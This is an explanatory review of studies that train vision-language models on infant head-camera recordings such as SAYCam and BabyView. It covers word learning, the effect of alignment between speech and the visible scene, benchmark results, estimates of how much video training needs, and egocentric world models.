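Sam was the only SAYCam child with transcripts when Vong and colleagues did this work, and his recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. In August 2026, Vong and Lake published a replication with all three children. They used automatic speech recognition to transcribe the whole collection, which gave them about 266,000 training utterances, seven times as many as before. The software was poor at telling speakers apart, so they kept everyone's speech, including the children's own.

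They first measured how much using automatic transcripts lowered accuracy. On the original 22 categories, a model trained on automatic transcripts of the same videos scored 56.9%, compared with 61.6% for the original model, though it also had a newer type of image encoder. Training on all of Sam's recordings, which tripled the number of utterances, raised the score to 63.2%. This gain was only about six points, perhaps because the extra videos showed the same rooms and objects.

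The team trained a separate model for each child and tested it on 41 categories of frames from that child's video and on photographs of objects in 60 categories. The other two children are known as A and Y. The table uses the BabyView study's CLIP cut-off of 0.24 for highly aligned utterances.

| | Sam | A | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of video | 221 | 141 | 137 |
| Training utterances | 122,571 | 72,810 | 71,101 |
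| Highly aligned utterances | 9,320 (7.6%) | 3,223 (4.4%) | 3,514 (4.9%) |
| Accuracy on the child's own frames | 51% | 43% | 49% |
| Accuracy on photographs | 36–37% | 30% | 28% |

All three models did better than chance on frames from their own child's home. They did worse on frames from the other two children's homes, but still better than chance.

Three architectures gave similar results. One averaged word embeddings, as CVCL had. Another used a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and could take context into account. The third was also trained to predict each next word. None was consistently best at matching words to pictures, although next-word prediction brought the model's word similarities closer to people's judgments. Results varied more with the child's dataset than with the architecture.

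Vong and Lake suggest that the number of highly aligned utterances drives these differences, because the three children rank in the same order on that number as on their models' accuracy on their own frames. Sam's recordings mostly show him playing with one parent, whereas A's contain much unrelated talk. The sizes of the differences fit this explanation less well. Sam had nearly three times as many aligned utterances as Y, but his model scored only two points higher. Y had 9% more than A, but Y's model scored six points higher. On photographs, A's model did slightly better than Y's. Each child's own-frame test also used different pictures, so things may have been easier to recognise in some homes than in others. Three children are too few to separate these possibilities.

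### Seeing a rug without a word for it

CVCL's weak score on photographs could mean that its image encoder couldn't tell the objects apart, or that it could, but the model hadn't linked the words to the right visual features. The labelled-image classifier's score of 90.7% on the photographs supports the second explanation, because its image encoder had learned only from Sam's video.

Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for such unnamed categories inside the network. They recorded how strongly each of its units responded to photographs of objects. They then used CLIP to score the same photographs against about 30,000 words, and labelled each unit with the word whose scores most closely matched its responses. To find a rug among four photographs, they chose the one that most strongly activated the unit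 labelled "rug", a word that doesn't appear in Sam's transcripts.

For words that occur in the transcripts, this method was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for CVCL's own word embeddings. For words that don't occur, it was right 76.8% of the time. A network trained on Sam's video without any speech did about as well, at 77.5% and 78.0% respectively. This is expected because Vong and colleagues had frozen most of CVCL's image encoder before adding words.

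The method makes the network look better than it is, because CLIP chose the units partly by using the test photographs. The method could also test only the categories for which it found a unit, fewer than half of the 200 in the collection. Even a version of CVCL with random weights had units that matched about 28% of the categories, so some labels are accidental. The classifier is stronger evidence for the same conclusion, that the network learned to distinguish many more things from Sam's video than it learned to name from the speech. The brain scans of two-month-olds suggest that infants also start to see categories before they know words for them.

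### Red cups and tiny cups

The failure is different for colour words. For *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*, Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025) generated 7,236 pictures of objects from 67 categories, varying the objects' colour, size and texture. A model might have to decide whether a picture showed a red, blue, green or yellow cup. Many combinations were odd, so a model could not rely on an object's usual colour.

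CVCL was at chance in matching every colour to its word, although colour words are common in Sam's transcripts, while CLIP was almost perfect. The researchers also tested vision alone, by checking whether each picture's embedding was closest to the average embedding for pictures of the same colour. CVCL did poorly, as did a network trained on Sam's video without words. A network trained with the same self-supervised method on ImageNet did much better, so the likely cause is the video, not the method. Unlike with "rug", CVCL's image encoder therefore held little visual information to link to the word "red".

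Both networks trained on Sam's video were better than web-trained ones at distinguishing sizes by sight. "Size" here meant how much of the picture an object filled, which changes constantly for a toddler who picks things up and puts them down. That may be why the networks learned it, though Batsell and colleagues do not establish the cause. CVCL's accuracy with size words was erratic, at 41.3% when the test used "huge" for large objects and 17.0% when it used "big", with chance at 25%.

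Phrases are even harder to learn. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a retrained CVCL on two benchmarks from BabyVLM, the predecessor of BabyVLM-V2. In the easier one, the model chose which of two short phrases, such as "wash cup" and "fill cup", matched a frame. It got 63.1% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

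The harder benchmark has an original frame, an edited version of it, and two phrases, each of which fits only one of the pictures. CVCL matched the original frame correctly in 63.0% of trials and the edited one in 41.9%, but got both right in only 11.5%. It follows that in about 82% of trials it was right about exactly one picture:

$$63.0 + 41.9 - 2 \times 11.5 \approx 82$$

The correct phrase differs between the two pictures, so a model that gets exactly one right has chosen the same phrase for both. In most trials, the edit did not change CVCL's choice.

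BabyVLM also added synthetic captions to the SAYCam training data, using simple language like that of adults talking to children. The captions make up for a shortage of speech that describes the scene, but they also make the result less informative about children, because they give the model help that Sam didn't get.

### Is the comparison fair to the child?

The 61 hours are about 1% of the time Sam spent awake between 6 and 25 months. Vong and colleagues assume that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 3.2 to 11 million over those 19 months, so CVCL's 225,000 words would be 2% to 7% of the words Sam heard. (The paper gives 0.8% to 2.2%, which doesn't follow from its figures.) CVCL had much less to learn from than Sam did, which strengthens the case that his experience contains enough information to learn some words.

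But the model passes over its 225,000 words four hundred times, for a total of 90 million, 8 to 28 times as many as Sam would have heard in those months. Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), argues that networks and children differ too much in their training environments and learning resources for such models to be evidence against innate knowledge of language. Jiang and colleagues read this partly as an objection to cycling through the data hundreds of times in shuffled order.

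The BabyCL model goes through Sam's recordings once, in chronological order. It stores earlier material and trains on samples of it alongside new material. It also learns from frames without speech and by grouping frames from the same few minutes.

| Training | Accuracy on Sam's frames |
|---|---|
| CVCL, shuffled, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| CVCL, one pass in order | 27.5% |
| CVCL, one pass in order, with more replay | 36.4% |
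| BabyCL | 43.4% |

So a model can learn some words without hundreds of passes, but it learns far fewer. BabyCL's memory also has room for 60% of the stream. When the researchers cut the visual part of the memory to 12%, BabyCL's best accuracy was 38.5%, only one point above the best result for CVCL with replay. Children remember their days and perhaps replay them, but they probably don't store most of what they have seen as images.

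### Familiar rooms and ready-made words

The original test frames came from the same videos as the training frames, so CVCL might have memorised particular scenes. Vong and Lake checked this by training a model only on Sam's other videos. It scored 57.1% on the same test, and a model trained on the videos used in the test scored 56.9%, so memorised scenes don't explain the result. But both sets of videos show Sam's house and things, so a model that has learned to recognise one blue ball can do well on the test without knowing much about balls. Accuracy dropped in other children's homes and dropped further on photographs, which fits CVCL's poor result on DevBench's four-picture task.

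The choice of test words also helps the models. For the 41-category test, Vong and Lake started from common early words, kept only very concrete ones, and required at least ten labelled examples in each child's video. They used CLIP to find likely frames, then checked those by eye, so objects that CLIP couldn't recognise never entered the test.

Nouns are a reasonable place to begin, since most of the roughly 300 words children understand by 18 to 24 months are nouns. Verbs are harder even to test, because parents often say "run" or "jump" while the child is doing it, and the camera then records mainly a blur. The computational linguist Eva Portelance told Scientific American that children also begin early to grasp verbs, sentence structure and abstract concepts from their own experience, and that the CVCL results didn't show that a model can do this with so little data.

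CVCL also received its speech as text, already divided into words. An infant hears continuous sound and has to work out that "wheresyourball" contains "ball". Vong and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but add that text leaves out intonation and emphasis, which might have helped the model. These experiments don't show which effect is larger. In the replication, the words came from a speech recogniser trained on a huge collection of other recordings, so the transcripts also brought in some outside knowledge.

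### From learnable to learned

CVCL, a network without strong built-in constraints, learned to match some everyday nouns to the right things in one child's home from a small part of that child's experience. This weakens the argument, made by some philosophers and psychologists, that children need such constraints because a word could have endlessly many meanings. The psychologist Jessica Sullivan, who helped create SAYCam, told Scientific American that she used to think such learning was impossible without specific machinery in the mind, and that the result had changed her view.

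CVCL's results don't show that children learn in the same way. A child might have the constraints even if a learner could start without them, and they might be what lets her learn "hand" despite the sand. Linda Smith, who studies infants' visual experience, called the work an elegant demonstration but insufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns language. CVCL also benefited from Sam's behaviour. He turned towards objects, picked them up and got adults to talk about them, so the recordings reflected choices that the model didn't have to make.

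The results also do not show that a model could learn words from every child's recordings. The contrastive model that Lin and colleagues trained on BabyView performed close to chance.

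## What happens when the same model is trained on well aligned and poorly aligned data?

To find out how much alignment matters, Lin and colleagues trained the same two models on each of the four corpora whose alignment they had scored: infant video, adult egocentric video, instructional video and captioned photographs. From each corpus they took 1.12 million words, about 4 million images and between 407,000 and 483,000 image-text pairs. This is a small amount of language, since the Princeton microphones recorded more than five times as many words in even the quietest home.

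The contrastive model, called CLIP+, trains mainly by matching images with texts. For every 100 steps of matching, it also takes 20 steps of filling in hidden words and 10 of self-supervised learning from images. The generative model follows the LLaVA recipe, with a small language model (GPT-2) that learns to produce the caption. For both models, the team first trained the image and text networks separately on the corpus in question. The scores below are each model's average over three training runs with different random seeds.

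The team expanded the set of captioned photographs by using web-trained models to find about 500,000 more images that fitted the captions. They also added 3.4 million web images without captions to train the image encoder. This corpus therefore differs from the infant video in what the pictures show as well as in how well the words fit them.

### Machine-DevBench

The team built a new test, Machine-DevBench, because existing tests were poorly suited to small training sets. For example, 21% of the words in DevBench's four-picture task never occur in the BabyView transcripts. Machine-DevBench uses only words that occur in all four corpora, sampled across the whole frequency range, from one occurrence to more than 512.

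Each of the roughly 3,700 trials has two pictures, so guessing scores 50%. In the 1,792 noun trials, the wrong picture comes from the same broad category as the right one, such as a cat when the word is "dog". The 359 adjective trials show the same object with different properties, such as a red mug and a blue mug. The rest test eight grammatical constructions:

| Construction | Example of a contrast |
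|---|---|
| Subject and verb | The dog eats and the cat sits, or the reverse |
| Subject and adjective | A red car and a blue truck, or the reverse |
| Negation | The bird is small, or is not small |
| Word order | The dog chases the cat, or the reverse |
| Prepositions | A cup on the table, or under it |
| Comparatives | The lamp is taller than the candle, or the reverse |
| Counting | Two dogs, or four |
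| Relative clauses | The man feeds the cat that is small, or the man that is small feeds the cat |

AI models wrote the captions, drew the pictures in photographic and cartoon styles, and discarded unclear trials. This filtering favors models that resemble the ones used to do it. Perception Encoder helped filter the word trials, and a smaller version of it scored 100% on adjectives. But the team's own models rank in a very similar order on DevBench, whose trials people wrote.

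The overall score is the average of a word score and a grammar score. Nouns make up nearly half the trials but only a quarter of the overall score.

| Training data | Contrastive, words | Contrastive, grammar | Contrastive, overall | Generative, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant video | 53.4% | 53.8% | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adult egocentric video | 50.2% | 51.5% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 60.6% | 51.6% | 56.1% | 51.5% |
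| Captioned photographs | 68.8% | 64.1% | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Web pairs (off-the-shelf CLIP) | 87.3% | 70.4% | 78.8% | – |

Both kinds of model scored close to chance when trained on everyday video and did best when trained on photographs. With about 480,000 image-text pairs, the contrastive model trained on photographs beat chance by more than half of CLIP's margin, although CLIP was trained on over 800 times as many pairs.

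The grammar score is less impressive than it looks, because a model can partly solve the counting and preposition trials by learning what "four" or "under" looks like. The photograph-trained contrastive model scored 96.3% on counting and 79.3% on prepositions, but 67.6% on word order and only 40.0% on relative clauses. Larger models can handle such sentences. An off-the-shelf version of LLaVA scored 96.8% on the grammar trials.

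### Shuffling the captions

The four corpora differ in many ways besides alignment. To isolate its effect, Lin and colleagues kept the same photographs and captions but paired a growing share of the captions with the wrong photographs.

| Captions reassigned | Contrastive, overall | Contrastive, nouns | Generative, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 77.5% | 61.9% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 76.8% | 57.7% |
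| 50% | 64.6% | 76.1% | 55.3% |
| 75% | 61.2% | 71.5% | 50.9% |
| 100% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 49.4% |

Only the pairing changed, so misalignment caused the decline. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment also explains the different results from the four corpora. This is plausible for the generative model, which lost over 90% of its gain over chance when three quarters of the captions were wrong. That model can always rely on the text alone.

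The contrastive model kept about two thirds of its gain with the same captions:

$$\frac{61.2 - 50}{66.5 - 50} \approx 0.68$$

Infant video is worse aligned than that. If 12.6% of utterances fit the scene, as the CLIP scores for BabyView suggest, the nearest equivalent is a set of photographs with about 87% of the captions reassigned. The team didn't test that share, but linear interpolation between the results for 75% and 100% gives about 55% overall and 60% on nouns. Accuracy fell more steeply as the mismatches increased, so the true values are probably higher. The model trained on infant video scored 53.6% overall and 52.0% on nouns. Weak alignment could therefore explain most of its low overall score, but it leaves at least eight points unexplained on nouns, the task with the most trials.

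A fitting utterance is often less informative than a correct caption, because the 12.6% figure is based on a modest cut-off. This comparison assumes the two are equally informative.

Mismatches may also do more harm in a home than among photographs. Contrastive training depends on how much more often an object is in view when someone says its name than it is in general. If a share *a* of the uses of a word fit the scene, and the object is in view a share *b* of the time anyway, that ratio is

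$$\frac{a + (1-a)\,b}{b}$$

Suppose dogs appear in 2% of photographs and a quarter of the captions are correct. A picture paired with "dog" is then about 13 times as likely as other pictures to show one. If a kitchen table is in view 30% of the time and 12.6% of the uses of "table" fit the scene, a scene paired with "table" is only 1.3 times as likely to show one. These percentages are invented, but they show why the same proportion of wrong pairs can obscure the link between word and object more for a common household object than for a dog in a photograph.

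### Better eyes for the same video

The models in the shuffling experiment also kept the advantage of a better image encoder. They all started with an encoder trained on web photographs, while the infant-video model started with one trained on infant video. Before any training with words, a simple classifier on top of the photograph-trained encoder classified ImageNet pictures with 71.9% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for the encoder trained on infant video.

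Good captions don't help much unless the image and text encoders are first trained separately. Without that training, and with only the matching task, the photograph-trained model averaged 35.8% on DevBench's word and grammar tests, where guessing averages 37.5%. With the full training procedure, it averaged 63.3%. Removing only the extra tasks from the matching stage lowered the average to 59.1%, so most of the difference came from the encoders' earlier training.

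In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models with different encoders on the same infant video. The video consisted of 2,441 hours of BabyView recordings from 48 children, which yielded 1.69 million frame-utterance pairs. Some encoders had been trained only on BabyView frames, and others on about 1.7 billion curated web images without captions. The encoders stayed frozen while the models learned to link words to what the encoders extracted from the frames.

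The model with the best web-trained encoder picked the right photograph out of four 81.6% of the time. Models with infant-trained encoders beat chance but did far worse at every dataset size. All the models learned from the same utterances, with their poor alignment, conversational wording and transcription errors. A model with a good enough image encoder can therefore learn common nouns despite these properties of the speech.

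A commercial vision-language model classified about 10% of the training pairs as aligned, though a check against human ratings suggested the true share was about 16%. Training only on the 172,000 pairs classified as aligned raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%. Removing them from the full dataset greatly reduced accuracy, while removing an equal number of unaligned pairs raised it slightly. The trained model thus learned mainly from the aligned pairs, and including the rest lowered its accuracy by only about seven points.

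The study also tested several other explanations for poor learning from infant video:

- **Few homes.** Training on one child or a few gave about the same accuracy as training on an equally large mixture of children. But the researchers tested this only with a web-trained encoder, so a lack of variety might still hinder an encoder that has to learn to see from the same homes.
- **Timing.** Letting the model choose among frames up to five seconds before or after the utterance helped somewhat, mostly with web-trained encoders.
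- **Unfamiliar test pictures.** On a separate test made of BabyView frames, web-trained encoders still did much better, although these frames resembled what the infant-trained encoders had learned from.

Blur, clutter and odd angles remain likely causes, because they affect what an encoder can learn from infant video. But the infant-trained encoders sorted the clean test photographs into categories almost perfectly when given the average embedding of each category. Performance was much worse when the model had to match a word to the right object in a crowded frame.

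Frank and colleagues' result shows a weakness in the models but doesn't explain how children avoid it, since no child sees 1.7 billion curated pictures. It also covers only nouns. A fuller test would pair BabyView frames with accurate written descriptions, reassign different shares of the descriptions to other frames, and train models with both kinds of encoder. If the infant-trained encoder still failed with accurate descriptions, the main obstacle would be the pictures; if it succeeded, the main obstacle would be the speech. Training on captioned photographs with an infant-trained encoder would then show how much of the photographs' advantage depends on using an encoder trained on photographs.

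### Why models of single children seem to do better

CVCL succeeded with Sam's recordings, while the model trained on BabyView, which has 14 times as many hours of video, scored near chance. These results came from different tests, so they may not conflict. Lin and colleagues also tested both models on DevBench, where they scored about equally poorly. The last column of the table shows where each score falls between guessing (0%) and a perfect score (100%).

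| Model and test | Score | Guessing | Distance from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL, frames from Sam's home | 61.6% | 25% | 49% |
| CVCL, photographs of single objects | 34.7% | 25% | 13% |
| CVCL, DevBench with two pictures | 59.2% | 50% | 18% |
| CVCL, DevBench with four pictures | 27.7% | 25% | 4% |
| BabyView model, DevBench with two pictures | 57.0% | 50% | 14% |
| BabyView model, DevBench with four pictures | 30.0% | 25% | 7% |
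| BabyView model, Machine-DevBench nouns | 52.0% | 50% | 4% |

CVCL's high score comes from pictures of Sam's own home. Away from it, CVCL does little better than the BabyView model.

Results also depend on which words are tested and which wrong answers are offered. Vong and Lake tested common, concrete words and drew the wrong pictures from randomly chosen categories, so a model might have to tell a ball from a kitchen. Machine-DevBench includes words that appear only once in a corpus, and it requires the model to tell a dog from a cat. A model that has learned only roughly what "dog" goes with could pass the easier test and fail the harder one.

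Differences in the training data probably explain less. The BabyView model drew on more hours of recordings but had no more pairs to learn from, with 468,000 pairs against CVCL's 600,000 frames. CVCL also had hand-made transcripts, but Vong and Lake found that these made only a small difference. The single-child results and the near-chance results are therefore compatible. Models can learn to recognise some named things in a familiar home without learning the words well enough to use them elsewhere.

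### What joint training does to the separate encoders

Some developmental researchers expect words and vision to help each other. A child who hears "cup" while looking at different cups might learn to see what they have in common. Lin and colleagues looked for this effect by testing the image and text networks before and after joint training. The vision score combines tests such as recognising objects, counting and judging depth. The language score combines tests of grammar and word meaning, on which guessing would score 50%.

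| Corpus | Vision: before | Vision: contrastive | Vision: generative | BERT: before | BERT: contrastive | GPT-2: before | GPT-2: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant video | 45.1 | 44.4 | 36.7 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 58.8 | 54.6 |
| Adult egocentric video | 45.1 | 45.2 | 31.6 | 75.2 | 73.0 | 57.3 | 53.9 |
| Instructional video | 47.1 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Captioned photographs | 55.4 | 55.5 | 49.0 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 58.1 |

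BERT is the contrastive model's text encoder. Joint training raised only four of the 16 scores, none by more than 0.2 points. Generative training lowered every score, even with accurate captions, so misalignment can't be the only cause of the declines.

Training on infant video made the encoder worse at recognising ImageNet objects but better at telling handwritten digits apart, a difference the averages don't show. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 38.5% to 30.6% after contrastive training and to 18.1% after generative training. Its score on digits rose from 65.3% to 76.4% after contrastive training and to 80.0% after generative training.

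Part of the harm comes from forgetting. Training the infant-video encoder to match words without continuing its visual task raised its typical error in judging depth from 0.53 metres to 0.85 metres. With the visual task included, the error was 0.52 metres. Children keep learning to see while they learn words, so models that stop their visual training are a poor guide to whether language helps a child's vision.

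Training on the shuffled photographs produced a sharper failure. The generative model's vision score was 46.4 with half the captions reassigned and 18.3 with three quarters reassigned. It scored 36.7 on infant video, where an even larger share of utterances doesn't fit the scene. The same share of mismatches evidently has different effects in different corpora, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing infant speech with shuffled captions.

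### The EgoBabyVLM Challenge

Lin's team turned the experiment into a public competition in May 2026. Meta's *What a submission is* allows any architecture, learning objective or order of training, but entrants may train only on BabyView's first release. They may not use other images, video, text or audio at any stage, even to pretrain an encoder. They must train each model with at least three random seeds, and the organisers mark an entry as verified once they can reproduce its scores from the published code.

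*EgoBabyVLM Challenge* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 tasks: ten that combine words and pictures, nine for vision and five for language. The team would count the challenge as a success if a model trained only on BabyView closed a meaningful part of the gap to web-trained models without damaging its separate encoders. That would suggest that models mainly need better learning methods rather than more data.

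The rule excludes the most effective known remedies, such as a web-trained image encoder or a web-trained filter that picks out the aligned utterances. It still allows some outside help, since the official baselines learn from automatic transcripts.

Frank and colleagues' October study comes closest to a reply, and it shares two authors with the original experiment. The encoders in its best models would break the rule, and its models trained on infant data used a later, larger release of BabyView. *Objects Before Words* and Jiang and colleagues' study also try to learn more from poorly aligned recordings, but they use SAYCam. The BabyVLM Challenge, a separate competition with a similar name, officially starts at a workshop described in NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026).

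### Video from smart glasses

Lin and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain why commercial models have trouble with video from wearable cameras. They cite a benchmark on which models answered only 24% to 52% of questions correctly. They also cite *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), which uses 29 hours of clips in which 348 people acted out scripted situations to test whether models can work out what a wearer wants to do. Lin and colleagues report that even the best models couldn't do this reliably.

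Newer models still have trouble, though not with everything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EgoPass-Bench*, recorded walks with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and asked what might get in the wearer's way. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best results of the models they tested:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is moving | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Whether the wearer or only the camera turned, and which way | 43.9% | 83.3% |
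| How a named object affects the wearer's path | 49.5% | 79.9% |
| Finding the relevant objects without a hint | 55.7% | 79.5% |

Always answering that nothing was relevant would have scored 36.8% on the last task.

Memory is another weakness. In *S-EMBER*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 388 hours of everyday video from 613 wearers of the same kind of glasses. They asked questions such as where the wearer had last put an object, and required the model to mark the stretch of video that contained the answer. The strongest model got both the answer and the stretch right 43% as often as people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly 50% of the time about things that had just happened, but only 29% about things more than eight minutes earlier.

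These failures are unlikely to come from speech that doesn't match the picture. The people who wrote the S-EMBER questions worked with the sound off, and GPT-6 Astra could usually see how an object was moving even when it misjudged whether the object mattered. A wearable camera's view also doesn't by itself stop a web-trained network from recognising things, since the web-trained encoders beat the infant-trained ones even on frames from children's own cameras. The remaining difficulties are more about following events over time and judging how they affect the wearer than about connecting words to objects.

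## Can a different learning objective get more out of a child's video?

Frank and colleagues found that models were much worse at learning words from children's recordings when their image encoders had also been trained on such recordings. The video may be poor material for learning to see, but the usual training methods may also be better suited to other kinds of images. DINO, for instance, relies on different crops of an image having much in common. Two crops of a product photo of a ball probably both show the ball, but one crop of a toddler's view of a kitchen may show a tap and another a highchair. A model trained with a method better suited to children's video might learn more from the same footage.

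### Early models of a child's vision

In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained a separate network on each SAYCam child's video. They cut the recordings into episodes of just under five minutes and trained the network to identify which episode a frame came from. The edges and colours in view change with every turn of the head, while the room and the people in it usually stay the same for minutes. The network should therefore learn to rely on lasting features such as the room and the people.

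A simple classifier on top of the network trained on Sam's video sorted ImageNet photographs with 20.9% accuracy. A contrastive method that ignored the order of the frames reached 16.4%, and an untrained network 1.2%. Training on video from all three children raised accuracy to about 25%. On frames from Sam's home and on videos of toys, networks trained to recognise episodes sometimes beat one trained on ImageNet.

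Orhan and Lake (2023) tried newer methods in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, and DINO worked best. They averaged each network's results on nine tests, such as recognising objects and places, and expressed them as a share of the results from a network trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Share of the ImageNet network's performance |
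|---|---|
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| All three SAYCam children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Sam only, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6% |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6% |

A tenth of ImageNet is about 128,000 photographs. Sam's 194 hours of video, sampled at five frames a second, contain 3.5 million frames. On these tests, one photograph was therefore as useful as about 27 video frames.

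The networks trained on children's video also depended more on the background behind an object. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that networks need training images that show objects against many backgrounds. The researchers also trained networks to complete a picture from its upper half. The network trained on Sam's video could continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it couldn't produce finer structure such as plausible legs on a dog.

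All these networks learned from still frames, but *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) trained models on SAYCam as video. Long and colleagues cite it as evidence that such models can learn to recognise actions.

### How much video would be enough?

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), Emin Orhan estimated that a network would need between a million and a billion years of video to reach human-level object recognition. Orhan's 2023 paper, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, put the figure at about 20,000 hours.

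The first estimate had increased only the amount of video. For the second, Orhan also varied the size of the network and the sharpness of the pictures. He trained 78 networks on up to 4,971 hours of video, about three quarters of it from adults' head cameras and a tenth from SAYCam. His training method, the masked autoencoder, hides 80% of a picture's patches and trains the network to fill them in. He then fitted a formula to the results:

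$$\text{accuracy} = V(n) \times S(d) \times P(r), \qquad \text{each factor having the form } a + b\log x$$

Here *n* is the amount of video, *d* the number of parameters in the network and *r* the number of pixels in each picture, and each factor has its own *a* and *b*. The factors multiply, so more video helps a large network with sharp pictures more than a small one with blurry pictures. Orhan's best network scored 71.4% on ImageNet. With four times as much video, four times as many parameters and four times as many pixels, the formula predicts 93.6%, above the 90% that he took as the human level. For his smallest network, he again estimated that reaching the human level by increasing only the amount of video would take millions of years of it.

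Orhan equates the 20,000 hours of video with 2.3 years of a child's life, but that assumes a child who never sleeps. At 4,000 waking hours a year, they take five years. His accuracy figures count an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. The networks also learned the category names from about 26,000 labelled photographs, and with 13,000 the predicted accuracy is 83.5%, below the human level. For distorted pictures, such as silhouettes, scaling video, parameters and pixels each by 25 raises the predicted accuracy only to 70.6%, just under the human average of 72.3%. That much video is about 124,000 hours, or 31 years of waking life. The formula also has no upper limit, so one more doubling at the same pace would take predicted accuracy on ordinary photographs past 100%, although Orhan reports broadly similar results with two other formulas.

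Long and colleagues projected that a network trained with DINOv2 would need over 10 million hours of child-like video, or more than 2,500 years of waking life, to match people or a network trained on ImageNet if only the amount of video increased. Unlike Orhan, they kept the encoder frozen while fitting the classifier. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of hundreds of millions, so none is a reliable measure of the data efficiency gap. But every estimate implies that adding video alone would not be enough within a childhood.

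The training method has mattered more than the number of hours. On the same 430 hours of BabyView, DINOv2 scored 52.2% on ImageNet, while Long and colleagues got 27.3% with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. Extra hours of BabyView didn't help DINOv2. But better methods may be reaching a limit on this test with head-camera video. V-JEPA2, a different method for learning from video, scored 53.5% after training on BabyView, and DINOv2 scored 54.4% after training on a much larger collection of adults' head-camera video. DINOv2 scores 84.5% when trained on more than 100 million curated images.

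### Predicting a frame from a few of its patches

Khai Loong Aw and colleagues at Stanford University changed both the training task and the way they get answers from the network. They describe the result, the Zero-shot World Model, in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026).

The network receives two frames from a video, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. It gets the whole of the first frame but only 10% of the second, and has to predict the rest. Each frame is a grid of 32 by 32 patches, so about 102 of the second frame's 1,024 patches are visible. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels in the set *M* of hidden patches:

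$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \lVert f_2(p) - \hat{f}_2(p) \rVert^2$$

where $f_2(p)$ is patch *p* of the second frame and $\hat{f}_2(p)$ is the network's prediction.

Suppose a toddler pushes a red cup across a table, and one of the visible patches shows part of the handle. The patch is too small to show what the cup looks like, so the network has to get that from the first frame. But it has to use the patch to work out how far the cup moves, because the first frame can't show that. The task therefore pushes the network to treat appearance and motion separately, without labels for either.

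A few patches contain most of the information about motion. The team tested the trained network on 100 web videos and measured its error only on patches that always stayed hidden. Revealing 10 patches of the second frame cut the error by 65%, and revealing 102 cut it by 90%.

Training used 102 million pairs of frames, roughly one for every frame in the 868 hours of BabyView. It didn't use the artificial colour changes that Orhan and colleagues' best network had needed and that they considered unrealistic for a child.

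### Getting answers by changing the picture

The trained network only produces pictures. To get an answer to a question, the team makes a small change to the input and looks at how the prediction changes:

$$x_\delta = \text{perturb}(x), \qquad \delta\Psi = \text{compare}\big(\Psi(x), \Psi(x_\delta)\big), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{aggregate}(\delta\Psi)$$

Here Ψ is the trained network and *x* is its input. The steps differ for each kind of question:

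| Question | Perturb | Compare | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did this point go? | Paint a white dot on it in the first frame | Predictions with and without the dot | Find where they differ most |
| Which of two points is farther away? | Use left-eye and right-eye views as the two frames, and paint a dot on each point | Predictions with and without each dot | Choose the point that shifts less |
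| Which pixels belong to this object? | Move one patch of the object | The original picture and the predicted one | Collect the pixels that moved |
| What happens when the hand moves? | Show where the hand ends up | The prediction, the first frame and the real outcome | Check which of the two frames the prediction is closer to |

To outline the cup, for example, a program moves a patch of its handle about 30 pixels to the right. The network predicts that the table will stay still and the rest of the cup will move too, because parts of a cup moved together in its training videos. The program measures which pixels moved, repeats this in eight directions and combines the results. It also gives the network the unmoved corners of the picture. Without them, the network could predict that the whole scene moves, as it would if the camera turned.

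The team calls this zero-shot because the network never trains on these questions or gets worked examples, though people had to design the procedure for each question.

### Results from 868 hours, and from one child

The table compares models trained on the same 868 hours of BabyView with the best supervised systems, which learned from labelled data. Motion is the share of points that a model located correctly, averaged over five margins of error from 1 to 16 pixels. Depth is the share of pairs of points in which the model chose the farther one; guessing would score 50%. Outlines is the area shared by an object's predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover. Physics is the share of predictions that were closer to the real outcome than to the first frame.

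| Model | Training video | Motion | Depth | Outlines | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model | BabyView | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 | 94% |
| DINOv3 | BabyView | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.48 | – |
| V-JEPA2 | BabyView | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.37 | 37% |
| Zero-shot World Model | 7,000 hours of varied video | 71.3% | 98.1% | 0.52 | 98% |
| Best supervised system | Labelled data | 62.5% | 100% | 0.62 | – |

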